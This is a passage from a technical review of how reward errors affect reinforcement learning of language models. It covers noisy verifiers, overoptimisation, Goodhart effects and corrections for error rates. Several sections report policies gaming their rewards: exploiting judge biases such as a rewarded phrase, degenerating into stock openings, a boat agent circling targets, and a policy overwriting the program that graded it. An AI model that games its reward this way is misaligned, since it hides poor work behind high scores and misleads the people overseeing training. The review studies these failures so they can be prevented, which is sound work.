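Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* that one model could learn despite many reward errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with PPO and flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, so that right answers to those questions scored 0 and wrong ones scored 1. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. With correct rewards it reached 75.9%. It did not learn when the rewards were flipped on 50% of the questions, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

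Flipping the rewards on 40% of questions gives an average $J$ of $1-0.4-0.4=0.2$, for which the theory predicts slow learning. But the rewards on any one question are either all correct or all reversed, so $J$ is 1 on most questions and −1 on the rest. If the same questions stayed flipped throughout training, Rad and colleagues' equation, which treats questions separately, predicts that the policy would unlearn the flipped 40%. The policy could then improve on new problems only if what it learns on one question carries over to others and the correctly scored majority has the larger effect.

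Plesner and colleagues compared errors that affect a whole group of answers with errors that affect single answers. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from MBPP, with 16 answers per problem and three unit tests per answer. The reward was the share of tests passed, with a penalty of 0.25 for answers without a code block. In one version, they reversed the test results for all 16 answers to a problem with a probability of 10%. In another, they decided separately for each answer whether to reverse its results. They drew new errors every time a problem came up and scored the trained models on 90 other problems with correct test results.

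The model scored 0.487 before training. Its best score was 0.900 with correct rewards, 0.891 with whole-group errors, 0.864 with single-answer errors, and 0.854 with individual test results flipped separately. GLM4 9B, a model from a different family, showed a similar difference between whole-group errors (0.900) and single-answer errors (0.866). The single-answer figures come from only one or two runs each.

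The average reward for an answer of given quality is the same in all these versions, so the difference must come from the comparisons within a group, not from $J$. When all the rewards in a group flip together, every advantage keeps its size and changes sign. If $p$ is the probability of a flip, the average advantage is $(1-p)A-pA=(1-2p)A$, where $A$ is the correct advantage. At $p=0.1$, an average of nine groups in ten have the correct advantages, and one pushes the policy in exactly the wrong direction.

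Errors on single answers affect many more groups than whole-group flips do. With 16 answers and a 10% chance of error on each, 81% of groups contain at least one mistake. These errors can also create differences in reward where there should be none. If all 16 answers are right, a whole-group flip gives them all 0, so every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on training. If the verifier wrongly rejects one of them, that answer gets an advantage of −3.9, and training pushes down a correct solution. This becomes more common as the policy improves, because more groups are then entirely right. Plesner and colleagues caution that the algebra alone does not prove which kind of error leads to better performance on new problems.

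They tested higher error rates only for whole-group errors, with three to six runs per rate. Qwen3 8B's score, averaged over two fixed points late in training, stayed within one percentage point of its clean score up to a 20% error rate and fell two points at 30%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be larger than one point. The best scores were clearly lower at 40% (0.817 on average) and 50% (0.599 on average).

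The score at a 50% error rate is still above the starting score of 0.487, although test results at that rate carry no information about which programs were right. Plesner and colleagues kept the penalty for a missing code block, which still taught the model to produce code in the expected form. Many early answers also ran out of space before finishing. Part of the improvement at lower error rates may likewise come from better formatting, which would make the model look more robust at programming than it is.

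### Why some runs lose far more

El Mansouri and colleagues also trained models on rewards with random errors, to test how much of the lost performance their correction for estimated error rates could recover. They flipped the reward of each answer separately and tried five models on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school-level word problems) and the harder MATH. Their uncorrected runs did much worse than those of Lv and colleagues or Plesner and colleagues. The table shows some of their results alongside the others. The scores are percentages on different tests, so only the difference within each row is meaningful.

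| Study | Model and task | Errors | $J$ | Correct rewards | Noisy rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues, as reported by Gupta and Joshi | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40% of questions | 0.2 | 75.9 | 72.0 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, Python | 10% of groups | 0.8 | 90.0 | 89.1 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, Python | 10% of answers | 0.8 | 90.0 | 86.4 |
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | $a=0.2$, $b=0.1$, per answer | 0.7 | 20.8 | 18.6 |
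| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, MATH | $a=0.1$, $b=0.2$, per answer | 0.7 | 52.2 | 39.5 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | $a=0.1$, $b=0.2$, per answer | 0.7 | 52.8 | 51.0 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | $a=0.4$, $b=0.5$, per answer | 0.1 | 65.7 | 35.0 |

Training length explains part of the difference. If errors mainly slow learning down, a run that stops early will end with lower accuracy. Plesner and colleagues' settings imply that each of their 374 problems came up about 33 times by the final comparison, with new errors each time, so the errors had many chances to cancel out. In Rad and colleagues' runs, each problem came up twice. El Mansouri and colleagues also trained for a fixed number of passes.

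They also included a KL penalty, which the other two GRPO studies left out. The balance-point formula shows that this penalty, depending on its strength, can make part of the loss permanent.

El Mansouri and colleagues did not use clipping in their main runs, so a wrongly rewarded answer could have a larger effect. Gupta and Joshi report that when El Mansouri and colleagues added clipping in a short experiment, accuracy under noisy rewards rose by about 6 points. Rad and colleagues had calculated that clipping does not change the average direction of learning when steps are very small. The 6-point gain suggests that real training steps are too large for that result to apply. El Mansouri and colleagues stress that clipping steadies the updates but does not remove the bias that the errors introduce.

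The effect also depends on the model, but neither Llama nor Qwen models were consistently more robust. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed while Qwen2.5-7B did well. In El Mansouri and colleagues' runs on MATH, Qwen3-4B lost almost 13 points, while Llama-3.2-3B lost less than 2 at the same error rates. Some of the apparent sensitivity to noise may be ordinary training instability. When Plesner and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on correct rewards, its score fell from a peak of 0.658 to 0.505 by the last evaluation.

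The studies differ in all these ways at once, so nobody can yet say how much of the loss each difference causes. A safe error rate can't be inferred from $J$ alone, because three of the runs in the table have $J=0.7$ and their losses range from 2 to 13 points.

### Rewards that ignore the answer

Shao and colleagues (2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards* that Qwen models got better at mathematics when trained on wrong or even random rewards, although a policy should not improve when a coin flip decides each reward, since $J$ is then zero. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) groups this result with several methods that use little or no correct feedback. It reports that some of them come close to ordinary training on Qwen2.5 but fail to transfer to Llama or to OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

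One proposed explanation is that clipping turns random rewards into a consistent push. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the clipping rule stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by a set proportion, 28% in Plesner and colleagues' runs. A token that starts at 90% can never reach that limit, because a 28% increase would take it above 100%. A token that starts at 2% reaches the limit at 2.56%, after which rewards can still lower its probability but not raise it further. Random rewards push up and down equally, so the net effect is to hold down rare tokens without affecting common ones. The policy becomes more likely to write what it already tended to write, and its accuracy rises if that was usually right.

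*Reasoning or Memorization?* argues instead that the improvement comes from contamination. If Qwen2.5 was trained on the benchmark problems and their solutions before reinforcement learning began, almost any further training that makes its answers more focused could make it reproduce solutions it had memorised. The improvement would then not appear on new problems, or in models that had not been trained on the benchmark.

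Lv and colleagues favour another possibility, that the model is already strong and training only has to change how it answers. They rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for using phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "First, I need to", without checking whether its answers were correct, and report that it still reached more than 70% at its peak. The model did only slightly better, reaching 72%, when they rewarded correctness but flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions. Most of the rise from 5% must therefore come from something other than learning which answers are right, so the flipped-reward result is weak evidence about how well that kind of learning survives errors.

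These explanations can all be partly true, but random rewards do not help every Qwen model on every task. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-3B gained only 0.6 points on programming at $J=0$, even with clipping. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-7B learned nothing when half the questions had flipped rewards.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute some claims that models can learn from entirely wrong answers, because the supposedly wrong data contained correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report that when Zhu and Kang collected a model's wrong answers to use as false references, 16.4% were actually right, because the official answer was incomplete or the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent one. A verifier using those references would pass about 16% of right answers. It would plausibly pass a smaller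 share of wrong answers, since each would have to match the particular mistake used as the reference. In that case, $J$ would be positive on average and the policy should learn. When the references really were all wrong, Zhu and Kang measured a loss of 9 points on MATH-500.

Results on Qwen models should therefore be compared with results from a reward that carries no information about correctness. Rad and colleagues include this comparison, and by that standard most of the 8 points their model gained from perfect rewards depended on correct feedback. At $J=0.7$, the model still gained 5.8 points. Plesner and colleagues excluded mathematics from their experiments, citing conflicting results for Qwen models on mathematical tasks. Their findings on GLM4 9B show that tolerance of moderate errors is not unique to Qwen.

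Newly generated problems offer another check, since a model cannot have memorised their answers. Egashira and colleagues generated the long sums described earlier, and random errors mostly just delayed learning there too. Gupta and Joshi note that OLMo was the exception, ending at a lower accuracy when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers.

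## What happens when reward errors follow a pattern

When reward errors follow a pattern, they reward the same kind of wrong answer every time, so training can reinforce it. Random errors tend to cancel out because each one rewards a different wrong answer.

### Why optimisation finds overrated answers

The simplest way to optimise against a reward is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy generates $n$ answers and the developers keep the one with the highest proxy reward. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error averages zero across all answers, but the answer with the highest proxy reward out of 16 has an average proxy reward of about 2.5, half true reward and half error, because an answer ranks first partly by being good and partly by being overrated.

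Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If the error $e$ is independent of the true reward and both follow bell curves with mean 0, then

$$\mathbb{E}[r^*\mid r]=r\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(r^*)}{\operatorname{Var}(r^*)+\operatorname{Var}(e)}.$$

Errors of this kind waste some of the optimisation, but a higher proxy reward still means a higher true reward on average.

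That changes when the largest errors all fall on one kind of wrong answer. Suppose 10% of a policy's answers are right and score 1. Another 1% are wrong but score 1.2 because they open with a phrase the grader overrates. The remaining 89% are wrong and score 0.

| Answers sampled ($n$) | Average proxy reward of the winner | Chance that the winner is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 33% |
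| 16 | 0.87 | 70% |
| 64 | 1.09 | 53% |
| 256 | 1.18 | 8% |

A small sample rarely contains an overrated answer, so the top score usually goes to a right answer. A sample of 256 answers contains at least one overrated answer 92% of the time, and whenever it does, an overrated answer gets the top score. In the table, the proxy reward keeps rising as the sample grows, while the true reward rises and then falls. This is called overoptimisation, and here a grader that misjudges one answer in a hundred is enough to cause it. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse by changing the policy so that overrated answers become common.

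### When the agent cannot tell which rewards are false

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, asked how well an agent could do if it knew some of its rewards were false and tried to allow for that. In one of their examples, a boat-racing game, an agent earned a high score by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race.

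Everitt and colleagues model an agent that moves between a finite number of states. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent observes a reward that may differ from it. The difference is fixed for each state, so averaging repeated observations does not reduce it. They measure regret, which is how much less true reward the agent collects than an agent that knows the true rewards.

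Their first result is that, without assumptions about which rewards are false or by how much, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. To prove it, they take any world and construct its mirror image, in which a state worth $r^*$ is worth $1-r^*$ instead. They then choose the errors in the mirror world so that the agent observes the same rewards in both. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in each. Over $t$ steps, its true rewards in the two worlds therefore add up to $t$.

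Everitt and colleagues do not find this surprising, since unrestricted errors leave no connection between the observed reward and the true one. Their second result is more troubling because it holds even in a much easier problem, where the agent can reach every state and stay there, many states have a high true reward, and only a limited number of states have false rewards. They construct a set of such worlds, each with at most two false rewards, in which the agent's average regret per step approaches $1-1/N$, where $N$ is the number of states whose rewards might be false. With ten such states, the agent loses nearly 0.9 per step out of a possible 1.

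This happens both to an agent that pursues the observed reward and to one that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones. After visiting every state, the second agent settles on the one it estimates to be best. In one of the worlds that fit its observations, that state has the lowest true reward of all. These are worst cases, so a typical agent may do much better, but they show that knowing some rewards are false helps little without evidence about which ones.

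The agent can overcome reward errors that follow a pattern if it gets feedback about a state while in a different state. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback. Their examples include watching an expert act, learning from stories, and receiving an occasional careful human evaluation. Suppose at most $q$ states give false feedback. If the agent can learn about each state from a state known to be safe, or from more than $2q$ different states, it can work out every true reward, by majority vote where necessary. Its average regret then falls to zero over time.

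This works when the error depends on where the agent is, as with a faulty sensor in one room. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that handling a supervisor's own systematic mistakes requires different assumptions. If a judge overrates confidently worded proofs, asking it about the same proof three times will probably produce the same mistake each time.

### Overoptimisation of learned reward models

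Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy can optimise against a learned reward model before the true reward starts to fall. Collecting human judgments throughout training would have cost too much, so they instead used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold reward as preferred. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a policy against each proxy. Every label agreed with the gold reward, so all the proxies' mistakes were generalisation errors.

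The gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. The gold reward, measured from its starting value, followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta_g d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta_g\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta_g$ describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce them. (Gao and colleagues write $\beta_g$ as $\beta$, but it is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) Both coefficients differ between the two methods. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta_g)$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta_g-1}$.

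Gao and colleagues found the curves by trial and error, and the second cannot hold near the start, where its slope is infinite. They chose the first using samples of up to 1,000 answers, but it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. Simple noise cannot fully explain the fall in gold reward, because independent bell-curve errors would have let the gold reward keep rising.

Larger reward models gave higher gold rewards, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was almost the same for every size, so the benefit of a larger reward model came from a smaller $\beta_g$. When trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

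Two other results were unexpected. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, although the larger policy might have been expected to exploit the reward model sooner. A KL penalty also made little difference to the gold reward at any given KL divergence from the starting policy, so it had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

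Later work found the same rise and fall in methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They also filled a gap. Gao and colleagues had found that more comparisons help but had no clear formula for how much. Aouad and colleagues prove that in a simplified model, with $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in true reward is at most

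$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards among answers and $p$ is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given question.

The bound means that moving further from the starting policy stops helping once $K$ reaches about $\log(pM)$. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises that limit by only 2.3. With $p=1$, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the highest possible gain by only 38%.

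The proof assumes that comparisons give no information about answers outside the data, but real reward models generalise to such answers. Aouad and colleagues therefore tested the formula in experiments like those of Gao and colleagues, using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. A curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. The formula describes where gains stop, but not how far the true reward falls afterwards, which depends on the errors.

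### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty is meant to prevent the fall by keeping the policy close to its starting point. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that it can fail when the reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error shrinks more slowly than exponentially as the error gets larger. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim for it.

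Suppose one reward model's errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, so one answer in a million has an error above about 4.75. In a second reward model, the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$, so one answer in a million has an error above 1,000. If the policy changes to write these one-in-a-million answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, the KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.08 in both cases. The average proxy reward rises by about 0.05 under the first reward model and by at least 10 under the second. With $\beta=1$, the KL penalty is larger than the gain under the first reward model but much smaller than the gain under the second.

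If the policy writes answers with errors above $t$ with probability $1/\sqrt t$, the average proxy reward rises by at least about $\sqrt t$, while the KL divergence is no more than about $2\log t/\sqrt t$. As $t$ grows, the proxy reward increases without limit and the KL divergence shrinks to zero. The policy almost always behaves as it did before training, so if true rewards are bounded, the average true reward hardly changes. The closed-form optimum for KL-penalised training does not exist in this case, because $Z(x)$ is infinite.

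When errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty instead keeps raising the true reward. They also measured the tails of some existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors, so their theorem about heavy-tailed errors is more a warning about future rewards than an explanation of the fall that Gao and colleagues observed. That theorem also does not apply directly to a verifier that can only give 0 or 1, since no single error can be larger than 1; such a verifier's errors do damage by becoming frequent.

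### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira and colleagues studied the effects of patterned reward errors in experiments on long sums. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps, mostly with a variant of GRPO. At each step, the model wrote four answers to each of 64 new questions. The researchers introduced one error pattern at a time, tracked the true reward throughout, and tested each model on 500 new sums.

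| Verifier | Qwen, % correct | OLMo, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts wrong answers at random, 50% of the time | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects right answers at random, 50% of the time | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers with a common formatting symbol | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
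| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The formatting error only delayed learning. The policy dropped the symbol and then learned from correct rewards.

Accuracy plateaued when the verifier accepted near misses or the word "Certainly". Under the near-miss verifier, almost every answer soon earned full reward, so nearly all the advantages were zero and learning stalled. Some of the earlier improvement may not have come from better arithmetic. The untrained Qwen model got 53.3% of the sums right when the researchers only made its sampling less random, most of the way to the 64.3% it reached after training under the "Certainly" verifier.

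Accepting "python" caused a collapse because the policy replaced its working with the code-like text described earlier, whereas the policy trained with "Certainly" put the word in front of mostly correct working. Once every answer contains the accepted word, $J$ is zero, and the theory for random errors predicts drift rather than collapse. The "python" policy lost its accuracy before reaching that point, by adopting a way of writing that gives wrong answers.

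Egashira and colleagues measured this link between a phrase and correctness. For a phrase $t$, let $S_t$ be the answers that contain it, and let $A^*(y)$ be the advantage that a perfect verifier would give an answer $y$. The conditional advantage is

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y).$$

It is positive if answers with the phrase tend to be better than average. The researchers chose about 60 three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's answers before training, and ran training once for each, with a verifier that accepted any answer containing the phrase. Four of these runs show the pattern:

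| Phrase | Answers containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |

A common phrase with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. In the first run, the policy ended up repeating the instructions instead of answering. A rare phrase with a negative conditional advantage did no harm, because answers containing it became rarer during training. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau whether they were common or rare, because the policy picked them up while learning to answer correctly. With one run per phrase and a narrow range of starting frequencies, these results do not establish how rare a phrase with a negative conditional advantage must be to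 do no harm.

An error also had to be reliable to cause a collapse. When the verifier accepted answers with "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the policies did not exploit the error.

The starting policy mattered too. With the verifier that accepted near misses, both base models plateaued, but Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, began to collapse. Egashira and colleagues suggest that this model could already produce near misses, so rewarding them did little to improve it.

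They also tested whether occasional use of a perfect verifier could prevent these failures. Where the faulty verifier had caused a plateau, using the perfect one at every tenth step meant that learning was only delayed. For "python", using it at every tenth step only slowed the collapse, and it had to be used at every second step to prevent it. Even then, the policies usually kept the rewarded phrase or habit and learned to combine it with correct working. Because the faulty verifier then gave every answer the same reward, all the learning came from the steps with the perfect verifier. For a task that only a specialist can grade correctly, checking half of all training steps would probably cost too much.

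### Wrong labels and leaky tests

Some patterned errors reward particular wrong answers without creating a trick that works on every question. For example, the reference answers may be taken from a model's own mistakes. The policy can then earn a reward on one question by repeating its usual mistake, but that mistake does not help it find the rewarded answer to the next question.

Zhu and Kang removed the labels that turned out to be right, which left 12,769 math problems with wrong reference answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on different mixes of wrong and correct references. Compared with training on correct references only, performance fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong, and the drop grew steadily to 9.8 points when all of them were. The policy trained only on wrong references did about as well as one rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. A policy trained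 with random numbers as references, which it could match only by luck, ended up worse than before training.

A policy can collect reward for its own mistakes, so Gupta and Joshi are only partly right to list these among the errors that a policy cannot exploit. Zhu and Kang's policy earned an average reward 149% higher on the wrong references than on the correct ones, because it already tended to make those mistakes. Its outputs also became less varied, and when given several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model did. The policy had no single habit that it could adopt on every problem to earn this reward, which may be why its accuracy declined gradually.

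*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports more optimistic results. It replaced correct references with the model's most frequent wrong answer, and Qwen models tolerated up to 70% wrong references in mathematics and science. Llama models, and Qwen models on problems about graphs, got worse at 50%. The two studies may not disagree by much, because Zhu and Kang measured a loss of just over 3 points on MATH-500 with half the references wrong, which could count as tolerance.

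Errors made by people can do just as much harm. Zhu and Kang checked 600 database-query examples, found mistakes in most of them, and corrected them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5% to 12% lower than training on the corrected ones.

Leaky unit tests, which pass some wrong programs, reward the same wrong program every time it appears. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) compared two ways of rewarding Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP problems. One group of runs used the original tests, about three per problem, and the other used about 100 newer tests per problem. Everything else was the same, and Zhang fixed the main analysis before collecting the data.

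The runs with leaky tests earned 8.4 points more reward during training, but their models were only 0.2 points worse on new problems. With 95% confidence, the loss was below 0.75 points. However, training improved the models by only about 2 to 3 points on new MBPP problems and less than 2 on a second set, which left little room for a larger loss. A loss of 0.75 points would be roughly a third of the total gain.

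The share of rewarded programs that failed the newer tests stayed near 15% throughout training. It should have grown if the policy had been learning to exploit the leaks. Zhang found that the untrained models already wrote most of the same wrong programs, so training mainly rewarded mistakes they would have made anyway. The wrong programs also had little in common. On the problem with the most persistent leak, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different.

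Zhang found no growth over 800 steps in two other small models. The evidence for one of them is weak, because the test would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time. All these models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. A more capable policy might find a general way to satisfy weak tests, such as writing code that handles only the inputs those tests are likely to contain.

### What decides the outcome

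Reward errors can make training slow down, stall or collapse. The outcome depends first on whether a single habit earns the model undeserved reward on many questions. If one does, a low initial error rate offers little protection, because training can make the habit more common. The error rate matters more when there is no such habit, as in Zhu and Kang's experiments with wrong references.

The policy must also come across the judge's pattern of errors, which depends partly on luck. Gupta and Joshi report several cases with real model judges. One judge tended to approve answers with generic openings, and by the end of training 94% of the policy's answers were the words "Thought Process:". In a study of another judge, five of ten training runs on MATH collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty answers.

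Policies can also take a long time to discover a bias they can exploit. In another study in the survey, researchers deliberately gave a judge eight biases. Policies learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. A run that looks healthy after 100 steps may therefore fail later.

Once the policy has found the habit, it may stop improving but keep what it has learned if the habit goes along with good answers, as "Certainly" did. If the habit replaces good answers, accuracy collapses. Gupta and Joshi report that, in experiments where a policy could overwrite the program that graded it, the policy learned to cheat most readily when legitimate rewards were scarce. The risk may therefore be greatest on hard problems, where right answers are rare.

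Developers can look for some of these weaknesses before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from each untrained model and checked which programs passed the original tests but failed the newer ones. In the main model, the results predicted the problems on which training would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Such a check is less likely to find a rare habit. If one answer in 10,000 contains the habit, taking 16 samples for each of 250 problems, or 4,000 in total, will miss it about two times in three. A training run as long as those of Egashira and colleagues produces 128,000 answers, so the habit would appear about 13 times even if training never made it more common.

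## Correcting rewards and preference labels for estimated error rates

If a verifier makes random errors at known rates, developers can rescale its rewards so that they average 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, although individual rewards will still be wrong. Developers can correct preference labels in the same way when some of them name the worse answer.

### Rescaling a binary reward

A verifier with false positive rate $a$ and false negative rate $b$ gives wrong answers an average reward of $a$ and right answers an average of $a+J$. Subtracting $a$ and dividing by $J$ restores the averages to 0 and 1:

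$$\hat r=\frac{r-a}{J}.$$

With $a=0.1$ and $b=0.2$, $J$ is 0.7, and the corrected reward is $9/7$ for a pass and $-1/7$ for a fail. Right answers pass 80% of the time, so they earn $0.8\times\tfrac97-0.2\times\tfrac17=1$ on average. Wrong answers pass 10% of the time, so they earn $0.1\times\tfrac97-0.9\times\tfrac17=0$ on average.

The corrected rewards have variance $b(1-b)/J^2$ for right answers and $a(1-a)/J^2$ for wrong ones, so they become noisier as $J$ falls. In the example above, the standard deviation for right answers is 0.57. With $a=0.4$ and $b=0.5$, $J$ is only 0.1, so a pass becomes 6, a fail becomes −4, and the standard deviation for right answers rises to 5. Estimating their average reward with the same precision then takes about 77 times as many answers.

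Dividing by $J$ enlarges the gap between the average rewards for right and wrong answers, but it also enlarges the scatter in the rewards by the same factor. The correction therefore restores the size of the signal without adding information to the verifier's output.

Developers also have to estimate $a$ and $b$ from answers they know to be right or wrong. Suppose they check 100 of each. If the true $J$ is 0.7, their estimate of $J$ has a standard error of about 0.05, so the estimated multiplier $1/J$ will probably be between 1.3 and 1.5. If the true $J$ is 0.1, the standard error is about 0.07, and the estimated multiplier could easily be 6 or 33.

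### Rewards with more than two values

In 2020, Wang, Liu and Li proposed a version for any finite set of rewards, which Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025) describe in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*. In its confusion matrix $C$, the entry $C(i,j)$ is the probability that a true reward $R_i$ is observed as $R_j$. Multiplying the inverse of $C$ by the vector of possible rewards gives the corrected value for each observed reward. With two possible rewards, this is the formula above. For a grader that marks proofs from 0 to 7, the matrix is 8 × 8, and developers would have to estimate 56 separate error rates.

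This method gives every observed reward of 4 the same corrected value, regardless of the situation or action. Chen and colleagues point out that this ignores useful evidence, because similar actions in similar situations should have similar true rewards. They train a second network, the distributional reward critic, to use that evidence.

The critic divides the range of rewards into bins. Given a situation, an action and its result, it predicts how likely the observed reward is to fall into each bin. The method then moves the observed reward into the most likely bin. If the bins are 1 wide, the observed reward is 4.3, and the critic gives the bin from 2 to 3 the highest probability, the policy receives 2.3. The training loss gives more weight to predictions that miss by many bins, which helps the critic learn rare high rewards. A more general version trains several critics with different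 numbers of bins and chooses between them by how their losses change.

Unlike the inverse matrix, the critic can reduce scatter, because it combines observations from many similar situations. It works only if the true bin remains the most common observation, which can be a stricter condition than $J>0$. For example, a verifier that rejects 60% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.4, so its rewards are still informative. But the critic would predict a reward of 0 for right answers, because most of them get 0.

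Chen and colleagues tested the critic on four simulated robots, randomly moving up to 70% of the rewards into other bins. Both versions achieved the best result or came within 5% of it in 44 of 48 settings, while the best earlier method did so in 11 or 12. Wang, Liu and Li's correction did worse than ordinary PPO on two of the robots, even with the true confusion matrix. The errors in these tests suited the critic because the true bin remained the most common. With six bins and 70% of rewards moved evenly into the other five, the true bin receives 30% of the observations and each of the others 14%.

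A language model rarely writes the same answer twice, so a critic for its rewards would have to estimate which answers are similar. The critic would then be a kind of reward model, with the same risk of generalisation error.

### Why GRPO can cancel the correction

GRPO computes advantages by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, which undoes the correction. For example, four answers with raw rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 have advantages of 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. Correcting the rewards changes them to 1.29, −0.14, −0.14 and −0.14 but leaves the advantages the same. The correction has an effect only if developers change how GRPO computes advantages.

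El Mansouri and colleagues confirmed this with Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, using $a=0.2$ and $b=0.1$. Accuracy was 75.7% without the correction and 75.4% with it. They then changed the divisor to an estimate of the variance of the true rewards, which they calculated by taking the variance of the corrected rewards and subtracting the part that the verifier's errors should have contributed. This raised accuracy to 77.9%, close to the 78.4% from correct rewards.

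The estimate is right on average but unreliable in a small group. If one answer in a group of eight passes at these error rates, the estimated variance is −0.09, because one is fewer than the 1.6 answers the verifier should pass on average even if all eight are wrong. Dividing by a negative number would reverse every advantage, so the divisor needs a positive minimum.

Dr. GRPO avoids the problem because it does not divide by the standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues used it for most of their experiments on GSM8K:

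| Model | $a$, $b$ | Correct rewards | Noisy, uncorrected | Noisy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.1, 0.2 | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.3, 0.4 | 74.3% | 62.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.4, 0.5 | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.1, 0.2 | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.3, 0.4 | 65.7% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4, 0.5 | 65.7% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

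The correction helped in every row, though it recovered only a small part of the loss for Llama at the higher error rates. At the lower rates, Llama did better with corrected noisy rewards than with correct ones. The correction is meant to restore the average update that correct rewards would give, which cannot explain the extra 5 points. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction can also act as regularisation, which keeps the model from fitting its training questions too closely. The extra points could also be due to chance. Gupta and Joshi list this study among those whose central results rest on a single random seed or a single pairing of policy and judge.

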